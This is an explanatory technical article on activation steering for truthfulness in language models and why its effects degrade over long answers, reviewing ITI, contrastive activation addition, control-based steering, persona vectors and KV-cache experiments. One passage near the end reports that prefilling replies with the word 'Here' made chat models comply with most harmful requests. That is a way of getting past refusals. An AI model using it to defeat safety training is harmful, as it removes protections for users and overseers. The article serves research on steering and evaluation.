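# How activation steering for truthfulness degrades over long answers and conversations

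## What is truthfulness steering, and what does it do at each token?

Truthfulness steering is a technique for making a large language model's answers more accurate without retraining the model. While the model writes, a program adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes from the text so far to produce the next word. The vector points in a direction that separates true statements from false ones in that particular model's activations. A single number, the steering strength (written α), scales the vector. Truthfulness steering is one kind of activation steering, which researchers also use to change traits such as flattery, sentiment and the tendency to refuse requests.

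The best-known experiments on truthfulness steering date from 2023 and tested it on answers a sentence or two long. But steering usually adds the vector at every token, so it does this many hundreds of times over a two-page biography. The effect depends on how the model generates text and where the vector is added.

### How a transformer writes

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in the user's prompt and whatever it has already written, then computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Ordinary generation does not revise earlier tokens, so a mistake in the tenth word becomes part of the input for every later word.

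Inside the model each token starts as a long vector of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (at the next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the vector of the i-th token. Each layer adds to this vector, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately. Attention carries information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones, so hᵢ depends only on tokens 1 to i.

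Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three kinds of smaller vectors from the residual stream: a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it can read. It weights each value in proportion to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where q is the query, kⱼ is the corresponding key and d is the number of entries in each key, so tokens whose keys closely match the query contribute the most. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, which goes back into the residual stream.

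The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. If a steering vector shifts a token's activations, it also shifts the keys and values computed for that token in the layers above the intervention. The cache stores these shifted keys and values, and the model uses them when it processes later tokens.

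### From contrasting examples to a vector

Steering relies on the observation that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space. To find such a direction, researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in the property of interest, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early version that needed only a single pair of prompts, one for the wanted property (such as love) and one for its opposite. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of what is specific to any one pair.

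The vector's meaning depends on how the two halves of each pair differ. Truthfulness pairs usually combine one question with a correct and an incorrect answer, while honesty pairs usually combine one situation with two different instructions. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, took true statements, told the model to be honest about them in one run and dishonest in the other, and extracted the main axis along which the activations differed. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, wrote 50 scenarios in which a user asks the model about a mistake that affected them. The system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) gives the model a job and describes the specific mistake it made. Each prompt has two versions that differ only in the last line, which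 tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. They fitted a classifier to the activations of the two sets of responses to find the direction, which was close to the difference between the sets' average activations.

Applying the vector takes one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

With fixed-strength steering, α and v stay the same at every token. The unit of α differs from paper to paper, so an α of 15 in one study may move activations less than an α of 2 in another. Herbster and colleagues scale their vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between honest and dishonest examples, while in other methods α is a number of standard deviations.

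Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the vector as a learned bias. Because it is a constant, it can't supply a missing fact such as someone's date of birth, but it can make the model more likely to use information it already has or to decline to answer. Braun notes that even vectors with a good average effect do little on some inputs and backfire on others. The truthfulness direction also overlaps with other concepts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, point out that a space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more independent concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and steering along one also affects others.

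### Inference-time intervention

The standard method built for truthfulness is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues developed in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. They started from the finding that a simple classifier using the model's activations could often tell a true answer from a false one, even when the model itself wrote the false one. They reported a 40% difference between the classifier's accuracy and the model's, although the comparison favors the classifier, which would score 50% by guessing.

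Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. Each question has several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs. They ran each pair through the model and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head they trained a probe, a linear classifier of the form sigmoid(θ·x), on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, was 83.3% accurate.

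They then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and steered only the top K, to disturb the model as little as possible. They chose K = 48 and α = 15 by searching over settings on a small part of the benchmark.

Each selected head needs its own direction. Two candidates were the probe's weights and the vector from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. With α tuned separately for each, the vector between the averages raised the share of true answers from 31.6% to 45.1%, while the probe's weights raised it to 36.3%. A random direction at a strength of 20 standard deviations gave 32.3%, so the gain came from the choice of direction and not simply from disturbing the activations. The comparison also suggests that the best direction for steering a model toward true answers differs from the one that best detects them.

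During generation, ITI shifts each selected head's output by α standard deviations along its direction before the output returns to the residual stream:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ(Attₕ(Pₕxₗ) + α σₕ θₕ)

P maps the residual stream into the head's smaller space, and Q maps it back. θₕ is the truthful direction for head h and is zero for heads outside the top K. σₕ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along that direction. The model repeats the operation for every token until the answer ends.

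The term ασₕθₕ does not depend on the token, so in each layer the intervention adds the same vector at every token. Li and colleagues show that one can write this constant vector into the model's bias terms and distribute the edited model. The edited model adds the same vector in its hundredth sentence as in its first, whether the next token is a date or a comma.

On the full benchmark, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's share of true answers from 31.6% to 54.5%, while its share of informative answers fell from 96.7% to 93.3%. These figures come from one random seed, and the heads and directions used for each half of the questions were learned from the other half. When restricted to 5% of the questions and averaged over three runs, ITI reached 49.1% true answers. Under the same limit, few-shot prompting, which puts sample questions and answers in the prompt and leaves the activations alone, reached 49.5%.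 LLaMA-7B is several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a constant push could change how often a model repeats a falsehood.

Informativeness needs its own score because the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and that reply counts as true. Stronger steering produces more of these replies, but at the chosen strength most of the gain appears to come from more substantive answers. When asked about the smashed mirror, the unsteered model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the steered model said that the pieces would break. Steering made some other answers worse. When asked which cigarettes doctors recommend, the unsteered model said that doctors recommend stopping, while the steered model said that smokers should choose the least harmful brand.

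The grading is more lenient than the percentages suggest. Li and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 as judges, which a human check found slightly generous on truthfulness, and each answer received a single verdict. One answer listed as having changed from false to true says that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart, which he was. Another answer counted as true calls Auckland the capital of New Zealand. Both answers avoid the misconception or wrong name that the question was meant to elicit, but they add a different error. An error in a side claim matters little in a two-sentence reply, but a biography consists largely of side claims.

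### Contrastive activation addition, and the choice of tokens

Much later work on steering uses a simpler method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). CAA uses pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question, one ending in "A" and the other in "B", where one letter stands for the target behaviour and the other for its opposite. The vector is the average difference in the residual stream at the position of that letter. CAA adds it at a single layer (the 13th works well in the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat) and doesn't select attention heads. The original study tested seven behaviours, which did not include truthfulness. The closest was hallucination. In the 13B model, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the hallucinating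 option from 0.54 to 0.42, and adding it raised the probability to 0.78. Variants differ in where they read the activations. *OPIUM* (2026), for example, builds its starting vector from the final token of the prompt.

A user of any of these methods also has to decide which tokens to steer.

- Steering the prompt tokens changes how the model represents the request. Every later token reads the altered keys and values through attention, but receives no push of its own.
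- Steering the generated tokens leaves the request intact and pushes each new token directly. CAA does this, adding its vector at every position after the prompt and at none before. The first word of an answer comes from the vector of the last prompt token, so a method that steers strictly generated tokens leaves that first choice alone.
- Steering both combines the two. Herbster and colleagues treat "all tokens" and "response only" as settings to choose between.

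Steering is commonly applied to every generated token, according to *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025). Zhu and Zhu question this practice and steer only a short span, sometimes a single token, starting at the end of the prompt. Early steering can still affect later tokens, both through the representations it changed and through the words it helped select, which become context for the rest of the answer. The two approaches differ by only a handful of steering additions in a ten-word answer, but in a thousand-token answer the difference can be between one addition and a thousand.

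### Truthfulness and honesty

Researchers often use "truthful" and "honest" interchangeably, but the evidence on long texts is hard to interpret without distinguishing them. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and "undeluded" if what it believes is true. An honest system with wrong beliefs will therefore say false things. Zou and colleagues accordingly divide failures of truthfulness into those where the model lacks the knowledge and those where it has the knowledge but says something else.

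*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with enough knowledge of its environment is truthful whenever it is honest, but a language model writing about an obscure chemist does not meet that condition. In practice, honesty also has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states.

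Herbster and colleagues tell the model in the system prompt that it missed a security flaw, then score whether it discloses this, counting omission as dishonesty. This tests honesty steering without requiring any knowledge of the outside world. A vector that gets a model to admit such a mistake may not make the dates in a biography more accurate. ITI counts as truthfulness steering because its directions come from labels of factual correctness, although it can only draw on what the model already represents. The distinction between honesty and truthfulness steering is not always clear. Zou and colleagues steered with a contrast between "give a truthful answer" and "give an untruthful answer" and described the result as greater honesty, but they measured it on TruthfulQA, where a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on multiple-choice questions rose from 35.9% to 42.4%.

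## How is steering strength chosen, and what do short tests miss?

No theory predicts the best strength for a steering vector. Li and colleagues advised users to set the strength, α, by trial and error, higher if they mainly want to avoid false replies and lower if they also want helpful ones. In the usual sweep, a researcher picks several layers (or numbers of attention heads) and several strengths, tests each combination on short questions, usually from TruthfulQA, and keeps the one with the best score. The researcher then uses this setting for all later text, whatever its length.

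TruthfulQA has two ways to score a model. The multiple-choice version measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer and gives the model a point if the most probable answer is true, without having it write anything. In the generation version, the model writes its own answer, and judge models rate whether it is true and whether it is informative.

Multiple-choice tests are easy to run, but they measure the model's preference between answers that people wrote in advance. Steering can make the model rank the true answer above the false one even if it would produce neither when writing freely. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluations should use contexts close to the model's eventual task, take the model's own probabilities into account, and include baselines. They re-evaluated two steering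 methods on behaviours that included truthfulness and corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct it), and found that some interventions were less effective than earlier work had reported.

Li and colleagues checked for side effects by measuring how well the steered model predicted ordinary web text and how far its next-token probabilities moved from those of the unsteered model. Both are sensible checks on a single step, but each prediction starts from text that people wrote, so neither check covers what happens when a model continues from its own steered words.

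### Truthfulness times informativeness

The main score for written answers is a product:

score = T × I

T is the share of answers the judge rates as true, and I is the share it rates as informative. A model that always replied "I have no comment" would have T = 1 and I = 0, so its score would be zero.

The product of the true and informative rates is a weaker safeguard against empty answers when only some answers are empty. Suppose an unsteered model answers ten questions, always informatively, and gets four right, for a score of 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40. Steering then turns three of the six false answers into "I have no comment" and changes nothing else. Seven answers now count as true and seven as informative, so the score rises to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A sweep would rank the steered setting higher, although the model still gives only four answers that are both true and informative. A cautious user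 may well prefer the three empty answers to false ones.

The product rises whenever T grows by a larger factor than I shrinks. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) reports an example for one of its baselines, activation addition (ActAdd), an early method that adds a fixed vector. On Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, ActAdd raised the share of true answers from 42.6% to 64.1% and lowered the share of informative answers from 97.3% to 76.6%, so the product rose from 41.5 to 49.1. Given these shares, the proportion of answers that were both true and informative could still have fallen, from as high as 42.6% without steering to as low as 40.7% with it.

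A large enough loss of informativeness does lower the score, which is the product of truthfulness and informativeness. On the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, ActAdd raised the share of true answers by 20 points, but informativeness fell from 94.8% to 53.8% and the score dropped from 40.2 to 33.3. Choosing a steering strength by this score therefore rules out settings that do severe damage, but can still lead to one that does moderate damage.

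### The same test in 2026

Skifstad and colleagues were testing a method of their own, A-LQR, which borrows the linear quadratic regulator from control engineering. A regulator of this kind computes corrections that keep a system near a target while penalising large interventions. At each layer k, the program measures how far the current activation z already lies along the truthful direction v, and adds

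u = (β* − v·z) K v

The target β* is λ times the distance between the average activations for true and false answers at that layer, so λ has the same role here as α elsewhere. The researchers compute the matrix K in advance from the model's own layers. The push shrinks as the activation approaches the target, which makes this a form of adaptive steering. The method steers the newest token at every layer, at each step of generation.

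The results on TruthfulQA look strong:

| Model | T × I, unsteered → A-LQR | Informative answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 → 67.8 | 96.1 → 92.7 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 → 63.6 | 97.4 → 96.7 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 → 76.3 | 96.4 → 94.4 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 → 84.7 | 97.0 → 97.6 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

Skifstad and colleagues included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check that their method was not fitted too closely to TruthfulQA. The two Qwen models lost about seven points on it, so they became more truthful on TruthfulQA but less accurate on other factual questions, which the main score does not measure. ITI, the method of Li and colleagues, improved truthfulness much less in the same comparison. It raised the truthfulness score on four of seven models, by seven points at most, and lowered it slightly on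 the other three.

The evaluation provides little information about writing quality. Skifstad and colleagues reported two measures of fluency in their toxicity experiments but left both out of the truthfulness experiments, reasoning that nonsensical answers would score poorly on informativeness. This is a fair argument about complete nonsense, but it is weaker for an answer that makes its point and then rambles, because the judge gives one label to the whole reply.

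The sampling settings also made some failures less likely to appear. Answers stopped at 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words. A repetition penalty of 1.2 discouraged loops by lowering the probability of tokens that had already occurred. At each step, the sampler considered only the most likely tokens, up to 30% of the total probability. These settings are ordinary for a short benchmark, but the results in the table don't cover the same steering applied to an essay without the penalty.

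The toxicity experiments show why one measure of quality is not enough. The researchers computed Dist-n and perplexity. Dist-n is the number of distinct n-word sequences divided by the total number, so it is low for repetitive text. Perplexity is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. They also built S-PID, a simpler controller with the same target as A-LQR. On very toxic prompts, a strong setting of S-PID cut toxic continuations by Llama-3.2-1B from 43.7% to 0.3%. A search on toxicity alone would have picked this setting, even though Dist-2 fell from 0.66 to 0.13 and Skifstad and colleagues describe the output as incoherent.

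In the main toxicity comparison, S-PID on the same model produced the opposite pattern. Dist-2 stayed near normal, at 0.60 against 0.65, but perplexity rose from 8.9 to 192. On Qwen-2.5-3B, perplexity rose from 9.0 to 376 while Dist-2 improved from 0.67 to 0.84. Dist-n rates a string of unrelated words highly because it contains hardly any repetition, while perplexity can miss a loop because repeated text is easy to predict. With a truthfulness vector, S-PID had the highest truthfulness-times-informativeness score of any method on Llama-3.2-1B, at 58.1, but the published results for that test include neither fluency measure, so readers can't tell from them whether the answers read well.

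For truthfulness, Skifstad and colleagues reused the controller parameters that had worked best against toxicity, which may not be the best ones for truthfulness. They built the truthfulness vectors from the answers in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version and tested on its generation version. Both versions ask the same questions, so a vector built from all of them would already reflect the answers to the test.

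Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) write in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that most earlier steering studies capped generation below 128 tokens. Their own limit was 256. To produce faulty text for training detectors, they steered two OLMo-2 models toward unfaithfulness to a source document, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of their vectors targeted truthfulness. Stronger steering generally increased the target trait, lowered coherence and made responses to different prompts more alike.

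Deshpande and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores identify useful settings. They trained a detector on the text from each setting and measured how well it recognised real failures. For unfaithfulness, the harmonic mean of steering success and coherence, which is low when either part is low, had a correlation of −0.05 with the detector's performance. Steering success alone had a negative correlation. Producing training data for a detector is a special use of steering, and each correlation rests on only 28 settings, but the result suggests that the best-scoring strength may not be the best one for the task. Their main results come from a single length, so they don't show how much of the damage began after the 128th token.

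### When standard benchmarks miss a collapse

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined most directly the gap between scoring well on benchmarks and producing readable text. They used persona vectors, which shift a model's character, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the six traits relate to safety (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and three to personality (humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist persona). Hallucination is the closest to truthfulness. For that trait, they prompted the model either to invent plausible details when it didn't know something or to admit uncertainty.

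For each trait, the researchers combined 20 questions with five pairs of system prompts, one calling for the trait and the other for its absence. They took the prompts for four traits from an existing collection and used GPT-5 to write the rest. To get the steering vector, they averaged the activations over all tokens of each response and took the difference between the two groups. In tests, they added the vector to the residual stream at one layer for every response token, with both positive and negative strengths. They used 20 new questions with all ten system prompts, which gave 200 responses per run, and averaged the results of five runs. GPT-4.1-mini scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. It was instructed to ignore whether the answer was correct when scoring coherence.

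Izawa and colleagues found that suppressing a trait reduced coherence only at high steering strengths, while amplifying one reduced it at lower strengths and more steeply. This held for all six traits in both models. They attribute the difference to amplification forcing the model into text it rarely produces, while suppression moves it toward neutral replies. Truthfulness steering is probably more like suppression, because it pushes a model away from errors and toward the kind of answer its developers trained it to give. If so, it could be applied more strongly than amplification before the text became incoherent.

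Standard benchmarks largely missed the loss of coherence. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so there is little steered text in which problems could appear. Perplexity in Qwen rose about equally in both directions and so did not reveal the asymmetry, while in Llama it followed the loss of coherence more closely. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, declined modestly, and only at strengths beyond the point where coherence collapsed.

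Sample responses from Qwen show how quickly this can happen. In these examples the system prompt already asked for the trait, and steering amplified it further:

| α | Humorous: trait / coherence | Defeatist: trait / coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 / 78.3 | 53.8 / 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 / 45.6 | 89.1 / 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 / 10.7 | 90.1 / 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 / 2.2 | 94.9 / 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 / 0.3 | 95.8 / 37.1 |

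Each row gives one response per trait, so the exact values matter less than the pattern. Selecting strength by trait score alone would give α = 1.0 for humour, where coherence has dropped from 78 to 46, and α = 2.5 for the defeatist persona, where it has dropped from 90 to 37. The same strength can also affect traits very differently. At α = 1.5, the defeatist answer rambles but remains readable, while the humorous one breaks down.

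That humorous answer to a question about recycling also shows where the text breaks down. It opens with a few odd but grammatical sentences and introduces a guide. It then gives garbled advice about paper and plastic bottles, and ends by repeating "like" and "no" over and over. A 50-token limit would have stopped it at about the point where the guide begins. This is a single example with a humour vector, but a TruthfulQA search could not detect this kind of failure.

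The coherence scores seem reasonably sound. Three people compared pairs of responses and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini about which was more coherent 91.7% of the time. But the pairs were easy to judge, because each contained one response scoring above 80 and one scoring between 10 and 30. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence for the collapse in coherence than for small differences between settings.

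### Steering fewer components

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to intervene. Since every earlier layer has added to it, a vector taken from it may include much that has nothing to do with the trait. They looked for the place where the trait first appears. In Qwen the persona direction changed abruptly after the attention step of layer 20, and in Llama after that of layer 14, and then stayed stable to the end of the network. Within that layer they ranked attention heads by how much each contributed to the direction:

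sᵢ = ⟨f(oᵢ)Wᵢ, f(MHA)⟩

Here f(oᵢ) is the persona vector computed from the output of head i, Wᵢ maps it into the residual stream, and f(MHA) is the persona vector of the whole attention step. In each model, the same three heads stood out for nearly every trait, though hallucination in Qwen relied on three others, one layer earlier. Switching off the top heads in Qwen, starting with layer 20, sharply lowered the trait scores, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

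They then compared five places to steer, scoring each by the best trait control available at a coherence of 80 or more, averaged over the range of coherence that all five could reach. Steering only the three heads won 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For adding humour to Qwen, it scored 60.7, against 17.8 for the usual intervention in the residual stream. For suppressing hallucination in Llama, it scored 89.2 against 13.7 on a more conservative version of the measure. In Llama, the exceptions were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream directly after attention worked better.

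The remedy resembles ITI, which also steers selected heads, though 48 of them. Three heads may not be enough for truthfulness, because Izawa and colleagues report that their "Style Modulation Heads" have little to do with factual content. In two larger models they found such heads in several layers, so the heads may also be harder to find as models grow. Coherence still collapses at high enough strengths, so a user who steers only three heads must choose the strength just as carefully.

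### Failures that need a longer text

Better metrics would catch some of what short tests miss, without requiring longer answers. A fault that occurs with the same small probability at every token will turn up in short answers if there are enough of them. Answering TruthfulQA's 817 questions at 50 tokens each produces about 40,000 tokens, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tokens would appear around 40 times. A researcher could use that rate to estimate how often the fault would occur in a long essay.

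The estimate is wrong if the risk rises as the text grows. Short tests can't distinguish a constant risk from one that compounds, because no answer in the sample is long enough to show the rise. Adding more questions only measures the risk in the first 50 tokens more precisely.

Other failures need more than 50 tokens to appear, such as repeating a whole paragraph, giving two different birth years in one biography, drifting off topic over ten paragraphs, or failing to follow an instruction about how the text should end. The limit also hides changes in length. Deshpande and colleagues found that stronger steering mostly shortened the responses of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and lengthened those of the 32-billion-parameter one, and a 50-token limit would hide the lengthening entirely.

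A score on short answers is no substitute for measuring the factual precision of a whole biography. Short tests miss even more in a conversation, because a strength chosen on single replies may stay in use for twenty turns, and each turn adds more steered text to what the model reads next.

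## Why could a small push at every token do growing damage?

The harm from steering could grow with answer length in two ways. If the risk is constant, every token carries the same chance of a breakdown, so a longer answer is more likely to break down because it has more tokens. If the risk compounds, damage early in the answer raises the chance of damage later.

If the risk of damage is the same at every token, an engineer can only lower that risk or keep answers short. If the damage compounds, it may be enough to stop steering after the first sentence or to remove whatever carries the damage forward.

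### Constant risk and compounding

Let p be the probability that the text breaks down at a given token, provided it has not broken down already. If p never changes, the chance of a breakdown somewhere in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Under compounding, p becomes pₜ, which depends on what happened before token t, and the chance becomes 1 − Π(1 − pₜ). The table compares a constant p of 0.1% with an invented case where p starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.001 percentage points per token, reaching about 1.1% at token 1,000.

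| Tokens | Constant risk | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 6% |
| 300 | 26% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99% |

A setting that fails on one short answer in twenty would fail on most thousand-token answers even without compounding, so more failures in longer texts are not by themselves evidence of compounding. At 50 tokens, it would take several thousand answers to tell the two columns apart.

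Text can continue after some errors, such as a wrong date. For these, the expected number of errors, np, is a more useful measure. If the risk stays constant, an answer ten times as long contains ten times as many errors on average, but the share of its claims that are wrong stays the same. Compounding would raise that share towards the end of the answer.

A test for compounding should measure the rate of new breakdowns at each position among answers that are still intact there. This rate can still mislead, because the same vector suits some prompts better than others. Suppose half of all prompts have a breakdown risk of 0.19% per token and half have 0.01%. The average starts at 0.1%, but the fragile answers tend to break down first, so by the thousandth token the rate among the survivors is about 0.04%, although no answer has become safer. This effect could hide real compounding. The rate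 can also rise for reasons unrelated to earlier damage, such as the growing length of the context.

### What carries over from one token to the next

At each step, the software computes the newest token's residual stream, queries and MLP outputs from scratch and adds the steering vector again. From that step, it keeps only the keys and values, stored in the KV cache, and the token it generates. Earlier steering can therefore affect the next token only through the cache or the text.

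Steering at a single layer limits how much damage can build up through the cache. Suppose the program adds its vector to the output of layer 14. Before the addition, the activations there depend only on layer 14 and the layers below it, which the vector doesn't affect. Steering can therefore change these activations only by changing the words. If a steered run and an unsteered run contain the same words, the activations are identical even at the thousandth token. This limit doesn't apply to the layers above 14. It also doesn't apply to methods that steer several layers, such as ITI, because a push at a lower layer changes what the higher steered layers receive.

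Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, measured what happens to a push after one step. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the persona of a deadpan nurse and pushed its activations toward those of an anxious beginner programmer, at layer 24 or 28 of 32, for up to 150 tokens. They then compared two changes:

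R = ‖next activation before its push − this activation after its push‖ / ‖this push‖

In three of the four settings Sun and colleagues studied, R was between 0.98 and 1.00, and the change was almost exactly opposite to the direction of the target persona. Each push had vanished by the next token. They call this "reset dynamics" and attribute it to a restoring force in the model.

The order of computation explains most of the result without any such force. The next token's activation never contained the previous push, so the step from a pushed activation to an unpushed one has to reverse that push. R will therefore be close to 1 whenever the push is large compared with the ordinary variation between tokens. In the fourth setting, the pushes were only 4 units instead of 18 to 36, and R rose to 1.64, as expected if ordinary variation outweighed the push. The experiment confirms that pushes at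 one late layer don't accumulate in that layer, but it doesn't show how they affect the text or the cache in the layers above.

The same researchers ran a small pilot with fixed-strength steering at layer 28. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 produced fluent text in the new persona's voice, but doubling it again to 4 produced "I totally totally totally totally". They kept only the first 120 characters of one sample per setting, so the collapse began within about twenty words, too early to require a slow build-up over hundreds of tokens.

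### Steered keys and values in the cache

The usual argument is that the cache carries the effects of each push forward, so they build up. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) suggest that each push affects later layers and later tokens, and that every step adds another push, until small changes compound into "oversteering". They present this as an intuition and don't measure the growth.

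Attention itself puts a ceiling on part of this effect, because the weights a head gives to the values sum to 1. If steering shifts the value of every answer token by the same vector b and the weights stay put, the head's output shifts by

b × (share of attention on steered tokens)

The share of attention on steered tokens rises as the answer grows longer and takes attention from the prompt, but it can't exceed 1. A thousand shifted values therefore move the output no further than one that receives all the attention. Zhu and Zhu use the same property to calculate how strong a push at one token must be to match weaker pushes at many. They multiply the strength by the ratio of the attention on all the steered tokens to the attention on that one. When they compared 128 steered positions with a single one in OLMo 3 7B, the calculated strength gave the closest match of those they tried. The limit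 on attention doesn't rule out compounding, because real steering also changes the keys and therefore the attention weights, but it does make the number of pushes a poor guide to the size of the damage.

Sun and colleagues tested the cache's effect by overwriting it. They recorded the keys and values from a run with the programmer persona and copied them at every step into a run with the nurse persona. They generated ten 50-token samples for each version and counted phrases typical of the programmer. They also computed the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words), which is low for repetitive text.

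| Layers overwritten | Programmer phrases per 100 words | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 |

Overwriting the cache at every layer made the model repeat phrases such as "three months, three months, three months". But the copied cache came from a different text, so it carried the programmer's words as well as the persona. To separate the two, the researchers ran both personas on the same text and copied the cache across. The activations at layer 28 still moved toward the programmer. They moved nearly as much as before when layers 9–20 were overwritten, and less when the late layers or all layers were. A changed cache can therefore alter later computation even when the words are the same.

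In a longer, 150-token run, the repetition did not get steadily worse. With layers 9–20 overwritten, the type-token ratio was 0.10 below that of an ordinary programmer run after 40 words and 0.07 below it at the end. This result comes from only three samples. Replacing the entire cache with another persona's is also a much cruder change than adding a steering vector, so the study is better evidence of what the cache can carry than of what steering adds to it.

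Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the effect of steered cache entries. His vector makes a reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, less likely to recheck its work, and he adds it only at paragraph breaks. He took 789 steered answers, averaging about 2,400 tokens, and ran the same text through the model with and without steering. Directly after a steered break, steering changed the probability of the next word by a median factor of 793. Past steering could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and there the median factor was 1.00, with 99.1% of the factors between 0.8 and 1.2.

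In an earlier run on 120 questions, repetition fell as the steered answers went on, and the steering worked as well in the fiftieth paragraph as in the fifth. This is the best direct evidence against damage through the cache, but only about 1% of the tokens in the replayed answers followed a steered break, whereas truthfulness steering normally alters every token. Vitenko suggests that the edits may not add up because there are so few of them. He also steered about 70% of the way up the network, which leaves most layers of the cache untouched.

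### The model's own words as context

A steered model's output becomes part of its input, and a language model tends to continue text in the same manner. A clumsy sentence makes another clumsy sentence more likely, and a false statement makes details that fit it more likely. This effect can continue without steering after the first error, and it reaches every layer, including those below the intervention.

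A few words can redirect a whole answer. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) made chat models begin their replies to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here", without changing any activations. The share of replies counted as compliant rose from 3.8% to 92.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 39.7% to 98.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In most of the models, this one word had nearly as much effect as a steering vector, but a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to resist tampering with its activations did not comply at all. The paper measured compliance by searching for set phrases, which may overstate the effect, since an answer that opens with "Here" is less likely to contain a stock refusal.

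Zhu and Zhu obtained a similar effect with steering. When they pushed only the last token of a prompt, the model wrote "Sorry" and then refused without any further push. In other tests, a push at the start changed how a model formatted its final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. These effects were intended, but unwanted ones could last in the same way. Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the effect persists through the altered activations or the words, because their experiments leave both in place. Steering for longer gave them a little more control but reduced the model's general ability further, which is consistent with either a constant risk or compounding damage.

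Context can also help a model recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off task using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate components. The models sometimes broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while the steering continued. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in this explicit way in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. The recent on-topic words explained part of the continued resistance but not all of it. These recoveries are rare, but they show that early damage does not always lead to more. The 3.8% figure does not measure how often a model recovers from badly degenerated text.

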